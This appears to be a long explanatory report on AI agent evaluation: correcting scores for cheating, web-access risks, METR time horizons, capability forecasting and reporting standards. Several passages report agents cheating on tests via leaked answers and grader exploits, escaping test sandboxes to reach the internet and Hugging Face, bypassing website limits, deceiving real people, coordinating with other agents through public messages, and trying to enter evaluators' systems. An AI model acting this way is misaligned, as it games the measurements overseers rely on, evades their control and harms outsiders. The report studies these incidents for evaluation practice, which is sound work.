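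The choice of tools also affected how repeatable the exercise was. Some of the existing tests it drew on used a language model to imitate the tools, so the same request could return different results. Seah and colleagues replaced the imitated tools with simulated ones written by hand. This made the test less realistic, but it gave every agent the same conditions and avoided unexpected effects on the real world.

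### Correcting the score

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each and passes 60. Reviewers read all the transcripts and find that the agent copied a leaked answer in 6 of its successes, and that a tool crashed in 8 of its failures. This leaves 54 valid successes and 32 valid failures. The score then depends on what the reviewers do with the other 14 runs.

| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
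|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60/100 | 60% |
| Count copied answers as failures | 54/100 | 54% |
| Remove the crashed runs only | 60/92 | 65% |
| Remove both | 54/86 | 63% |
| Repair the test and rerun both; the agent solves 4 of the 6 and 5 of the 8 | 63/100 | 63% |

Reviewers would report 54% if they checked only the successes and 65% if they checked only the failures. A developer could therefore get a lower score on a dangerous-capability test, or a higher one for an advertisement, by choosing which transcripts to read.

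Removing the runs in which an agent cheated works well only if the removed tasks are about as hard as the rest. An agent may cheat mainly on tasks that it can't solve otherwise, and then removing those tasks makes the test easier. Rerunning the tasks avoids this problem but requires more runs, and the agent may find another way to cheat.

When cheating is common, the choice of how to score it can make a result almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the agent completes half the time. In METR's standard scaffold, the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gave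 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR instead based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

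### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is a blocklist of websites that the agent may not open. It can only stop leaks that someone already knows about, and copies of a test spread to other sites. Many test authors include a marker string so that developers can keep the test out of their training data, but Han and colleagues found copies where other people had removed the string. A long blocklist also blocks useful pages. CAISI had given agents internet access during the software repairs to install the programs they needed, and o3 used the same access to get the newer code.

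Evaluators can also save a copy of part of the web and let agents search only that. Every model then searches the same pages, and nothing it does reaches a live site. A copy made before the test's release also can't contain answers uploaded later. But the evaluators have to guess which pages an agent will need. An agent that runs an unusual but sensible search may find nothing, so a frozen copy could lower the scores of the best searchers most.

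Private tasks keep the answers off public sites, but they are expensive to write and outsiders can't check them for mistakes. An agent that types a private question into a search engine also reveals it to the company that runs the engine. Secrecy doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting the grader either. The highest cheating rate CAISI found was on its own version of CVE-Bench, which includes private tasks.

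Any of these measures can fail, so evaluators still have to review transcripts. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. If an agent cheats successfully in 0.3% of its runs, as on Cybench, a reviewer who reads 100 random transcripts has only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one case.

Language models can read far more transcripts than people can. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving a model a list of known forms of cheating for each test, with examples and a category for anything else. People then confirmed the successful cases. In one test by Wang and colleagues, an AI judge found 83% of the answer leaks that human reviewers had identified and raised no false alarms.

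AISI paid about £300 for a review of this kind, which applied ten checks to 90 failed runs. Checking all 6,390 transcripts at that rate would cost about £21,000, though probably somewhat less because successful runs tend to be shorter.

### When a test reaches the real internet

A mistake in a test with live tools can affect people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder describes this as an attempt to get a test's solution. METR's investigation in August found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

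The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three in which Claude had done so from inside a test environment. A larger search of about 481 million transcripts found a fourth case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That case dated from January, but nobody noticed it until August.

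AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents didn't need to escape. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations, including attempts to deceive them. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, and found no evidence of real harm. It stresses that it had switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, so the conditions differed from ordinary use.

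One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left. This is a problem for safety and also for the score, because the formulas for repeated runs assume that each run is independent.

A fault in a task normally just lowers the score, but it can also push an agent towards cheating. In some of the runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. In a separate AISI test that a mistake had made impossible, a model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. Faulty tasks don't fully explain the cheating, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended and still broke out of its limits.

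In October 2026, Anthropic stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations. Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

Cutting off the web during a test protects outsiders and makes results easier to repeat, but customers and attackers will still have access. AISI allowed web access because a capable human attacker would have it. A test without it may understate what an agent can do, widening the elicitation gap between the agent's measured and achievable performance.

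Evaluators can limit access without removing it entirely. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is building finer controls on what agents can reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. But stopping a run creates another scoring problem, because nobody knows whether the agent would have solved the task by permitted means.

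### A few long tasks, studied closely

Some work is hard to simulate because it depends on live websites and other people. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent a few long, realistic tasks and closely study what it does.

A large benchmark usually needs tasks that a program can grade, and agents can exploit the program. A researcher who follows a whole run instead can notice a copied answer or a crashed tool. Suppose an agent has to build and publish a phone app, and it writes a good app but gets stuck on a login page. An automatic grader would give it zero, but an observer could record that it built the app, help it past the login and see whether it can do the rest.

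A score is unreliable when it comes from only a few attempts. If an agent succeeds in its only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. With three successes in three attempts, the interval still starts at 29%. The choice of tasks also matters a great deal, because a handful of tasks may happen to suit the agent.

The results are also hard to repeat. Websites change, a service may close the agent's account, and one observer may help the agent more than another does. Next year's model may do better only because a website has become easier to use. A test that involves the public needs someone who can stop the agent at any moment, which is expensive when a run lasts for days.

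A benchmark with many repeatable tasks is better for comparing two models. Open-world evaluations are more useful for finding out whether an agent can do a new kind of work at all, because one well-documented success is informative. They can also show what stopped the agent, which helps evaluators judge whether a better tool or a small change to the scaffold would let it succeed.

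## How do evaluators measure where capabilities are heading?

Even a carefully checked score soon becomes a poor guide to what the best models can do. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that by the end of the year the leading model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours. The record was then about 5 hours. By early March it was about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative.

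A capability trend shows how measured capability changes across successive models. Safeguards take time to build, so developers need the trend to estimate, months ahead, when a model may reach a capability threshold. Percentage scores on a single test are badly suited to this because they stop at 100%, and a test that was hard for GPT-2 is too easy to measure a current model's capability. Evaluators therefore need a scale that covers both very weak and very strong models.

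### Measuring difficulty in human working time

METR's time horizon, the length of task in skilled human time that a model can complete, usually refers to a 50% chance of success, though METR also reports it for 80%. It isn't the time the agent spends working, which is typically several times shorter. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated it as follows:

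1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take up to 30 hours.
2. They timed skilled professionals in over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the length.
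3. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and recorded every run as a success or a failure.
4. For each agent, they fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
5. They plotted the resulting horizons against the models' release dates.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic one. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the chance of success is:

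p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by the slope β each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the task has to be 2.3 doublings shorter than 2 hours. The 80% horizon is therefore 120/2^2.3, or about 24 minutes. On an 8-hour task, which is two doublings longer than the 50% horizon, the model's chance of success is about 23%.

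Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, much as in this example. The 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR does not report horizons at that level because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A model with a 2-hour horizon may consistently complete some 2-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

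Evaluators use a logistic curve partly for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially as the time a human needs increases. The two curves gave similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. They differ more at high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 2 hours, exponential decay gives an 80% horizon of about 39 minutes, while the logistic curve gives 24.

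### How fast the horizon has grown

To estimate the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ h = a + (release date)/d

In the original study, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling every 207 days, or about seven months. METR announced this result in March 2025. By then there were signs that progress had sped up since 2024.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a revised set of 228 tasks. The table compares the old and new doubling times and converts each into growth per year.

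| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year, original | Growth per year, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

One reason the first row barely changed is that METR reused its old estimates for the models from before 2023. In the second row, the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. That made the line steeper even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

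The choice of period matters even more than the choice of tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, read the new figures as tenfold growth per year. It expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly.

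METR's next update showed no sign of that slowdown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, which is again tenfold growth per year. The seven-month figure from March 2025 was an average going back to 2019, so the two estimates don't show that progress became twice as fast between those dates. The new doubling time is a little longer than the 89 days METR reported in January for models since 2024.

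The update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and results were weaker on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Coding is well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check whether code works, but a program can't easily check whether a research direction is worth pursuing. Applying the 3.6-month figure to judgment tasks therefore requires separate evidence.

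Small differences in doubling time have large effects on a forecast. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of a working month. A model would reach that horizon in spring 2028 if the doubling time is seven months, or in spring 2027 if it is 3.6 months.

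The starting point is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks were by then too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. The old trend of doubling every seven months would have predicted 6.8 hours for Opus 4.6. That is inside the interval, so this result alone could not show that progress had sped up. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

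### How aids change the trend

The aids given to each model can also affect the slope. Suppose improvements in the models alone would double the horizon every seven months, and over 14 months evaluators also improve the scaffold enough to double it once more. The measured horizon then doubles three times, or once every 4.7 months. Someone who attributes all three doublings to the models will overestimate how fast the models are improving.

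Keeping the scaffold fixed avoids this, but an old scaffold may suit new models badly. METR instead chooses a scaffold for each model using a small development set, with options that include ReAct and the developers' own agent programs. Its trend therefore describes models with reasonably well-chosen aids. METR moved its tests to different software in January and checked how much this changed the results. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in the old software to 6.0 in the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in the old software. On the full revised set, the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizons in both, so the move explains little of the steeper trend.

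The token budget has a larger effect. AISI estimates 80% horizons for its narrow cybersecurity tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, it found that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. With 50 million tokens, it found a 60% steeper trend for recent models. If that trend held over the whole period, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

The larger budget also raises the horizon of the current leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The number of doublings is:

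log₂(14/2) = log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8

At 4.7 months per doubling, 2.8 doublings would take about 13 months, so an evaluator who used the smaller budget would have underestimated what the leading models could do with the larger one by about a year of progress.

The budget changes the slope because newer models make better use of extra tokens. If 20 times as many tokens multiplied every model's horizon by seven, the whole line would move up but its slope would stay the same. The budget is probably not the only obstacle on long tasks. The tokens needed rise at most in proportion to human time, so if agents failed only because they ran out of tokens, a 20-fold budget should have raised the horizon at least 20-fold, rather than the sevenfold increase observed.

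### Forecasting ordinary and well-elicited agents separately

A forecast, like a test, needs to specify whose use of a model it describes. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes separate predictions for agents with little elicitation and no specialisation for the test, and for the best agents anyone would build.

They made their predictions in two steps. First, they fitted a line that relates a model's release date to its Elo rating, which comes from people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve that relates the rating to the score on an agent benchmark:

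rating = a + b × date

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(rating − m)))

Here m is the rating at which an agent solves half the tasks. An intermediate rating is useful because far more models have one than have results on any particular agent benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues tested several forecasting methods on 38 past models by using the older ones to predict the newer ones.

In February 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by the beginning of 2026, agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the best agents 87%. The paper warned that these forecasts might be too conservative because its method ignored recent gains from using more computation to answer each question.

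The warning was right for ordinary agents. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the same model scored about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard, using a minimal scaffold with only a command line. The forecast for low elicitation was therefore about 20 points too low, and the forecast for the best agents was about 6 points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between the two scores, but the actual gap was about 7.

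This is probably because developers had started to train models to plan, use tools and check their work, so an elaborate scaffold had less to add. Scores near the top of a benchmark also have less room to rise, and some of the remaining tasks may be faulty, so elicitation may still matter on harder work even though the gap on SWE-bench Verified is small.

### Does today's best score become tomorrow's ordinary one?

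If models absorb what scaffolds used to provide, a heavily elicited score may show what an ordinary set-up will achieve later. On the time-horizon scale, one can estimate the delay directly. If an aid raises the horizon from h₀ to h₁ and the ordinary horizon doubles every d months, the ordinary set-up should catch up after:

delay = d × log₂(h₁/h₀)

The same calculation that gave 13 months for AISI's larger token budget can help with planning. Suppose a developer has promised safeguards at a 40-hour horizon, and the ordinary horizon is 10 hours and doubles every four months. The developer seems to have eight months before it needs them. But if good elicitation already doubles the horizon to 20 hours, a skilled team could reach the threshold in four months.

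Evaluators can make a similar forecast from the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated. If developers multiply their training compute by four each year, an aid worth five times the compute gives a model the performance that plain models would reach about 14 months later. For an aid worth 30 times the compute, the lead is about two and a half years. Both figures are probably too long, because training methods also improve. They also assume that an aid will help the next model as much as it helps this one, which the results on SWE-bench Verified give reason to doubt.

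There is some evidence that plain models do catch up. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Mythos Preview without tools beat ChatGPT agent's record with tools within a year. Another example is written reasoning, which began as a prompting technique. Researchers can measure what a model can still do when they don't let it write out any reasoning. *Think Fast*, a study based on data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra has since been tested on the same tasks, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives it a probable horizon of 15–40 minutes. That is longer than GPT-4o's 5 or 6 minutes on METR's tasks with written reasoning and tools, although the two sets of tasks differ.

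The estimate for Astra is rough because the model solves nearly everything in the set. The wider range is 8 minutes to an hour, and even the low end is above the forecast for 2028.

AISI points out that falling token prices also give more people access to capabilities that once required a prohibitive budget. But models will still need some aids, such as a browser for current facts. A score that counts the best of 100 attempts, chosen with an answer key, is weak evidence of when a single attempt will do as well.

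### Merging many benchmarks into one index

Human timing is slow and expensive, and many benchmarks don't have it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, dispenses with it and estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the models' own scores. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In the index, a model with capability C has an expected score on a benchmark of:

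score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The program fits all the values of C, D and s at once. Models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as they share enough of them to be linked. Evaluators can therefore compare a 2023 model with a current one even though no single benchmark suits both.

Epoch AI chose the scale's arbitrary units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI later found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. METR used the index in its study of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026),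 METR found that progress since October 2025 has been roughly twice as fast as before, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times.

The formula has no term for tools, though the index combines question-answering tests with tests of agents. This omission does little harm if every model takes a given test with the same tools, because the program then estimates a lower difficulty for that test. It causes problems when some models have tools that others lacked.

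Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 per point. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50% on it without tools and 65% with a browser. Since ln(0.65/0.35) / 0.1 is about 6.2, the browser makes the model look 6.2 points stronger on this test. At 14 points a year, that is about five months of progress. If the index gives equal weight to nine other benchmarks on which the model has no browser, it rises by only about 0.6 points. But if developers test each new model with better tools than the last on most benchmarks, the errors all push the index up and it rises too fast.

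Merging many tests therefore reduces the effect of an unusual set-up on one of them, but doesn't remove a bias they share. It also hides which kind of ability improved. Two models can both score 170 when one is better at mathematics without tools and the other is better at long tasks in a terminal. A time horizon is narrower, but readers can look at the tasks behind it.

### Is METR's curve the right one?

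METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible function f(log₂ t), shared by all the models, which can rise steeply in some places and gently in others.

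The function was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat region, tasks that take people longer are only slightly harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. Two versions of their method beat METR's on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are old models such as GPT-4. For some of these, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

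Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth in the horizons. They found that their estimates of the models' underlying ability, which are not measured in human time, follow METR's published horizons almost exactly once rescaled. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on these tasks well, even where its conversion into minutes is wrong.

They also found that repeated runs are less informative than they seem. If runs were independent, METR's curve would predict that an agent gets the same result in every run for about 60% of its tasks, but the actual figure is 83%. Repeating those tasks adds little information, and new tasks would add more.

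METR had already tried flexible curves, and they did not predict better than a simple logistic one. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate curve for each model, which leaves too little data for each. Separately, METR has defended its choice of an exponential trend over time, which fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. METR sees no slowdown that would justify an S-shaped trend.

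This matters most for longer tasks. Another flat stretch could begin at 50 hours, for example, and horizons would then rise sharply with little real progress. A steep stretch would make progress look slow. METR's standard fit would not show either one.

### The missing human times

METR has timed people on few of the long tasks that now matter most. Of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more in the January 2026 set, only 5 had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. METR acknowledges the problem and warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. In January, it had doubled the number of long tasks, which cut the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. The November update then added much longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates.

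Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every recorded time is twice the true one, every horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same because the whole line on the logarithmic chart moves up by one doubling. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and confirmed this pattern. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking account of failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

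An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, an important possibility that ErnestScribbler could not test. These people would finish the hard tasks faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have, so the recorded times for long tasks would be too short and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR's chart shows. If estimators instead exaggerated the length of very long tasks, the true horizon would be growing more slowly than the chart shows. For example, if the true time rose only as the 0.8 power of the recorded time, a measured doubling time of 4 months would really be 5 months.

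### Software tasks and real work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR agrees that the horizons don't carry over directly to other work. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In the original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, such as those without clear feedback, but improved on them at a similar rate. The rate varies even within software. For 2024 models, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 143 days on METR's own tasks and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, where the task lengths are guesses at how long an experienced maintainer would need.

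METR times skilled people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. A task that METR counts as 2 hours might therefore take a regular employee 7 to 24 minutes. METR recommends thinking of its 2-hour tasks as 2 hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a sharper version of this criticism. It compares time horizons that forecasters extrapolated from the Epoch index with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its internal work, and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models, the gaps fell to 33 and 41 times.

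The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation rather than a METR measurement, so part of the gap may be extrapolation error. Differences in what counts as a task could explain much of the rest. If the companies' figures refer to their own employees' working time, the difference between employees and newcomers accounts for a factor of 5 to 18. Real assignments also include some that nobody could complete as stated, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to these. If 15% of tasks were impossible, the model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6 would have to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks of a given length to succeed at 80% of all of them. Its 80% horizon would fall from 24 minutes to 5, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 120 minutes to about 80.

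Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. A constant share of impossible tasks, or a constant difference between employees and newcomers, would not explain this, because either would lower every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Four months is a short time, and the tasks that staff hand over may have become harder as the models improved. But if the slower growth continues on comparable tasks, METR's doubling time will not be a good forecast of how quickly AI takes over work inside these companies.

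## What should a report of such a test contain?

A report should state what aids the model had, how many attempts it made at each task and what the evaluators counted as a success. Without these details, a score such as 60% of tasks solved means little.

### What a reader needs to know

A measured score shows what one set-up achieved, but the capability C(A, b) depends on the best set-up allowed. To judge how far the score might be from the capability, a reader needs to know the set-up, the budget, how hard the evaluators looked for a better set-up and how precisely they measured the score.

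The report should give the exact version of the model, name its scaffold, and list its safeguards and tools. "With tools" is too vague, because it could mean only a calculator or a browser that might let the agent find the answer key. The report should also describe any instructions, since these made a large difference on ClawsBench.

The report should give the limit on tokens, time or money per run, and the score at half that limit, to show whether the score was still rising as the limit increased.

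Elicitation effort means how many prompts and scaffolds the evaluators tried, for how long, and whether they tuned them on the test tasks themselves.

The report should state the number of tasks and runs, whether the agent found out if its answers were right, and which runs the evaluators excluded or repeated, because the result depends on all of these. It should also include a confidence interval and a human baseline. Without the baseline, readers can't tell whether a score of 60% is better than experts, who might get 40%, or much worse, if they get 95%.

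### Two reports of one result

Suppose a company tests a model, K, on 100 security puzzles. The table compares a poor report of the runs with a good one.

| Item | Poor report | Good report |
|---|---|---|
| Model | K | K, version of 3 March |
| Safeguards | not stated | Off (helpful-only version) |
| Tools | "With tools" | Command line and web browser, with known solution sites blocked |
| Scaffold | not stated | ReAct loop, code published |
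| Budget | not stated | 5 million tokens per run; the score was 52% at 2.5 million |
| Runs | not stated | 5 per puzzle, 500 in all |
| Feedback | not stated | None, and one submission per run |
| Elicitation effort | not stated | Two people for three weeks; 30 prompts, compared on 40 other puzzles |
| Exclusions | not stated | 10 runs that copied a solution count as failures; 15 crashed runs repeated |
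| Human baseline | 70% for professionals | 70% for 20 professionals with the same tools, one attempt and up to 4 hours per puzzle |
| Score | 81% | 58% of runs; 81 puzzles solved at least once in five runs |
| Uncertainty | not stated | 95% confidence interval for the 58%: 51–65% |

The poor report is accurate, but it would lead a reader to conclude that K beats professionals. The 81% counts a puzzle as solved if any of five runs succeeded, while the professionals had one attempt each. On a single attempt, K solved 58% and the professionals 70%. K's score was also still rising when its token budget ran out, so a larger budget could change the comparison.

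If the company treated all 500 runs as independent, it would report an interval of 54–62%, which is too narrow because the five runs at each puzzle tend to have the same result. CAISI published a report in 2026 on statistical models for calculating such intervals. These models divide the variation in scores among its sources and estimate how hard each question is.

### A real report: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

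The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a test called Zero Energy, in which an agent has to break into a simulated company network. AISI had deliberately left a way into its earlier simulation, The Last Ones, but it put none into this one. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The results were:

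| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The five hours in Constantin's headline come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Because AISI also reported the medians, readers can see that a typical run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

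Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build one. A human baseline would instead require people to attack the same network under the same conditions.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% for its success rate. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run was excluded because an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. Counting that run as a failure would give 11 successes in 12 runs, or 92%, so the exclusion makes little difference. But all of these runs were on one network, Zero Energy. They show how reliably the models can beat that network, and more runs on it would not show what share of real company networks the models could break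 into.

AISI also disclosed several conditions that limit what the result means. The table draws on the accounts by Thesis9 and Constantin.

| Condition | How it limits the conclusion |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | The result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them |
| The network had automated defences but no security team | It does not show whether an agent could avoid detection or do damage on a live network |
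| A set-up error gave the agents extra access at the start | It is weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than about moving around once inside |
| The agents had no internet access | They could not look up solutions, but a real attacker could look up other useful information |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | The agents had fewer ways in, but also less to work through |
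| GPT-6.2 Astra was a version from before its release | The released version may perform somewhat differently |

Whether the safeguards were on has a large effect on the results. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the safeguards on, the newer model might therefore have looked less capable than the older one. A reader who doesn't know the setting could mistake a refusal for inability or assume that anyone with an account could repeat the attack.

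The set-up error affects the most important claim based on this test. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating. The agents had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can find new routes through a well-secured network, but weaker evidence that they can carry out an attack from beginning to end. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

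GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are less informative than the other models' successes. Thesis9 reports that AISI cautioned that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI has not yet run Zero Energy on models from other developers, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead of them.

### Papers that test old models

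Academic papers often leave out much more than AISI did, and many of them test models that were already outdated at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how outdated, in four steps:

1. They searched the OpenAlex database for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303.
2. A classifier selected 18,574 that evaluated such models, in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.
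3. They looked up the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was possible for 12,668 papers.
4. They compared each paper's models with the highest-scoring model that was publicly available when the researchers ran the test.

gap = index of the best public model at the time − index of the tested model

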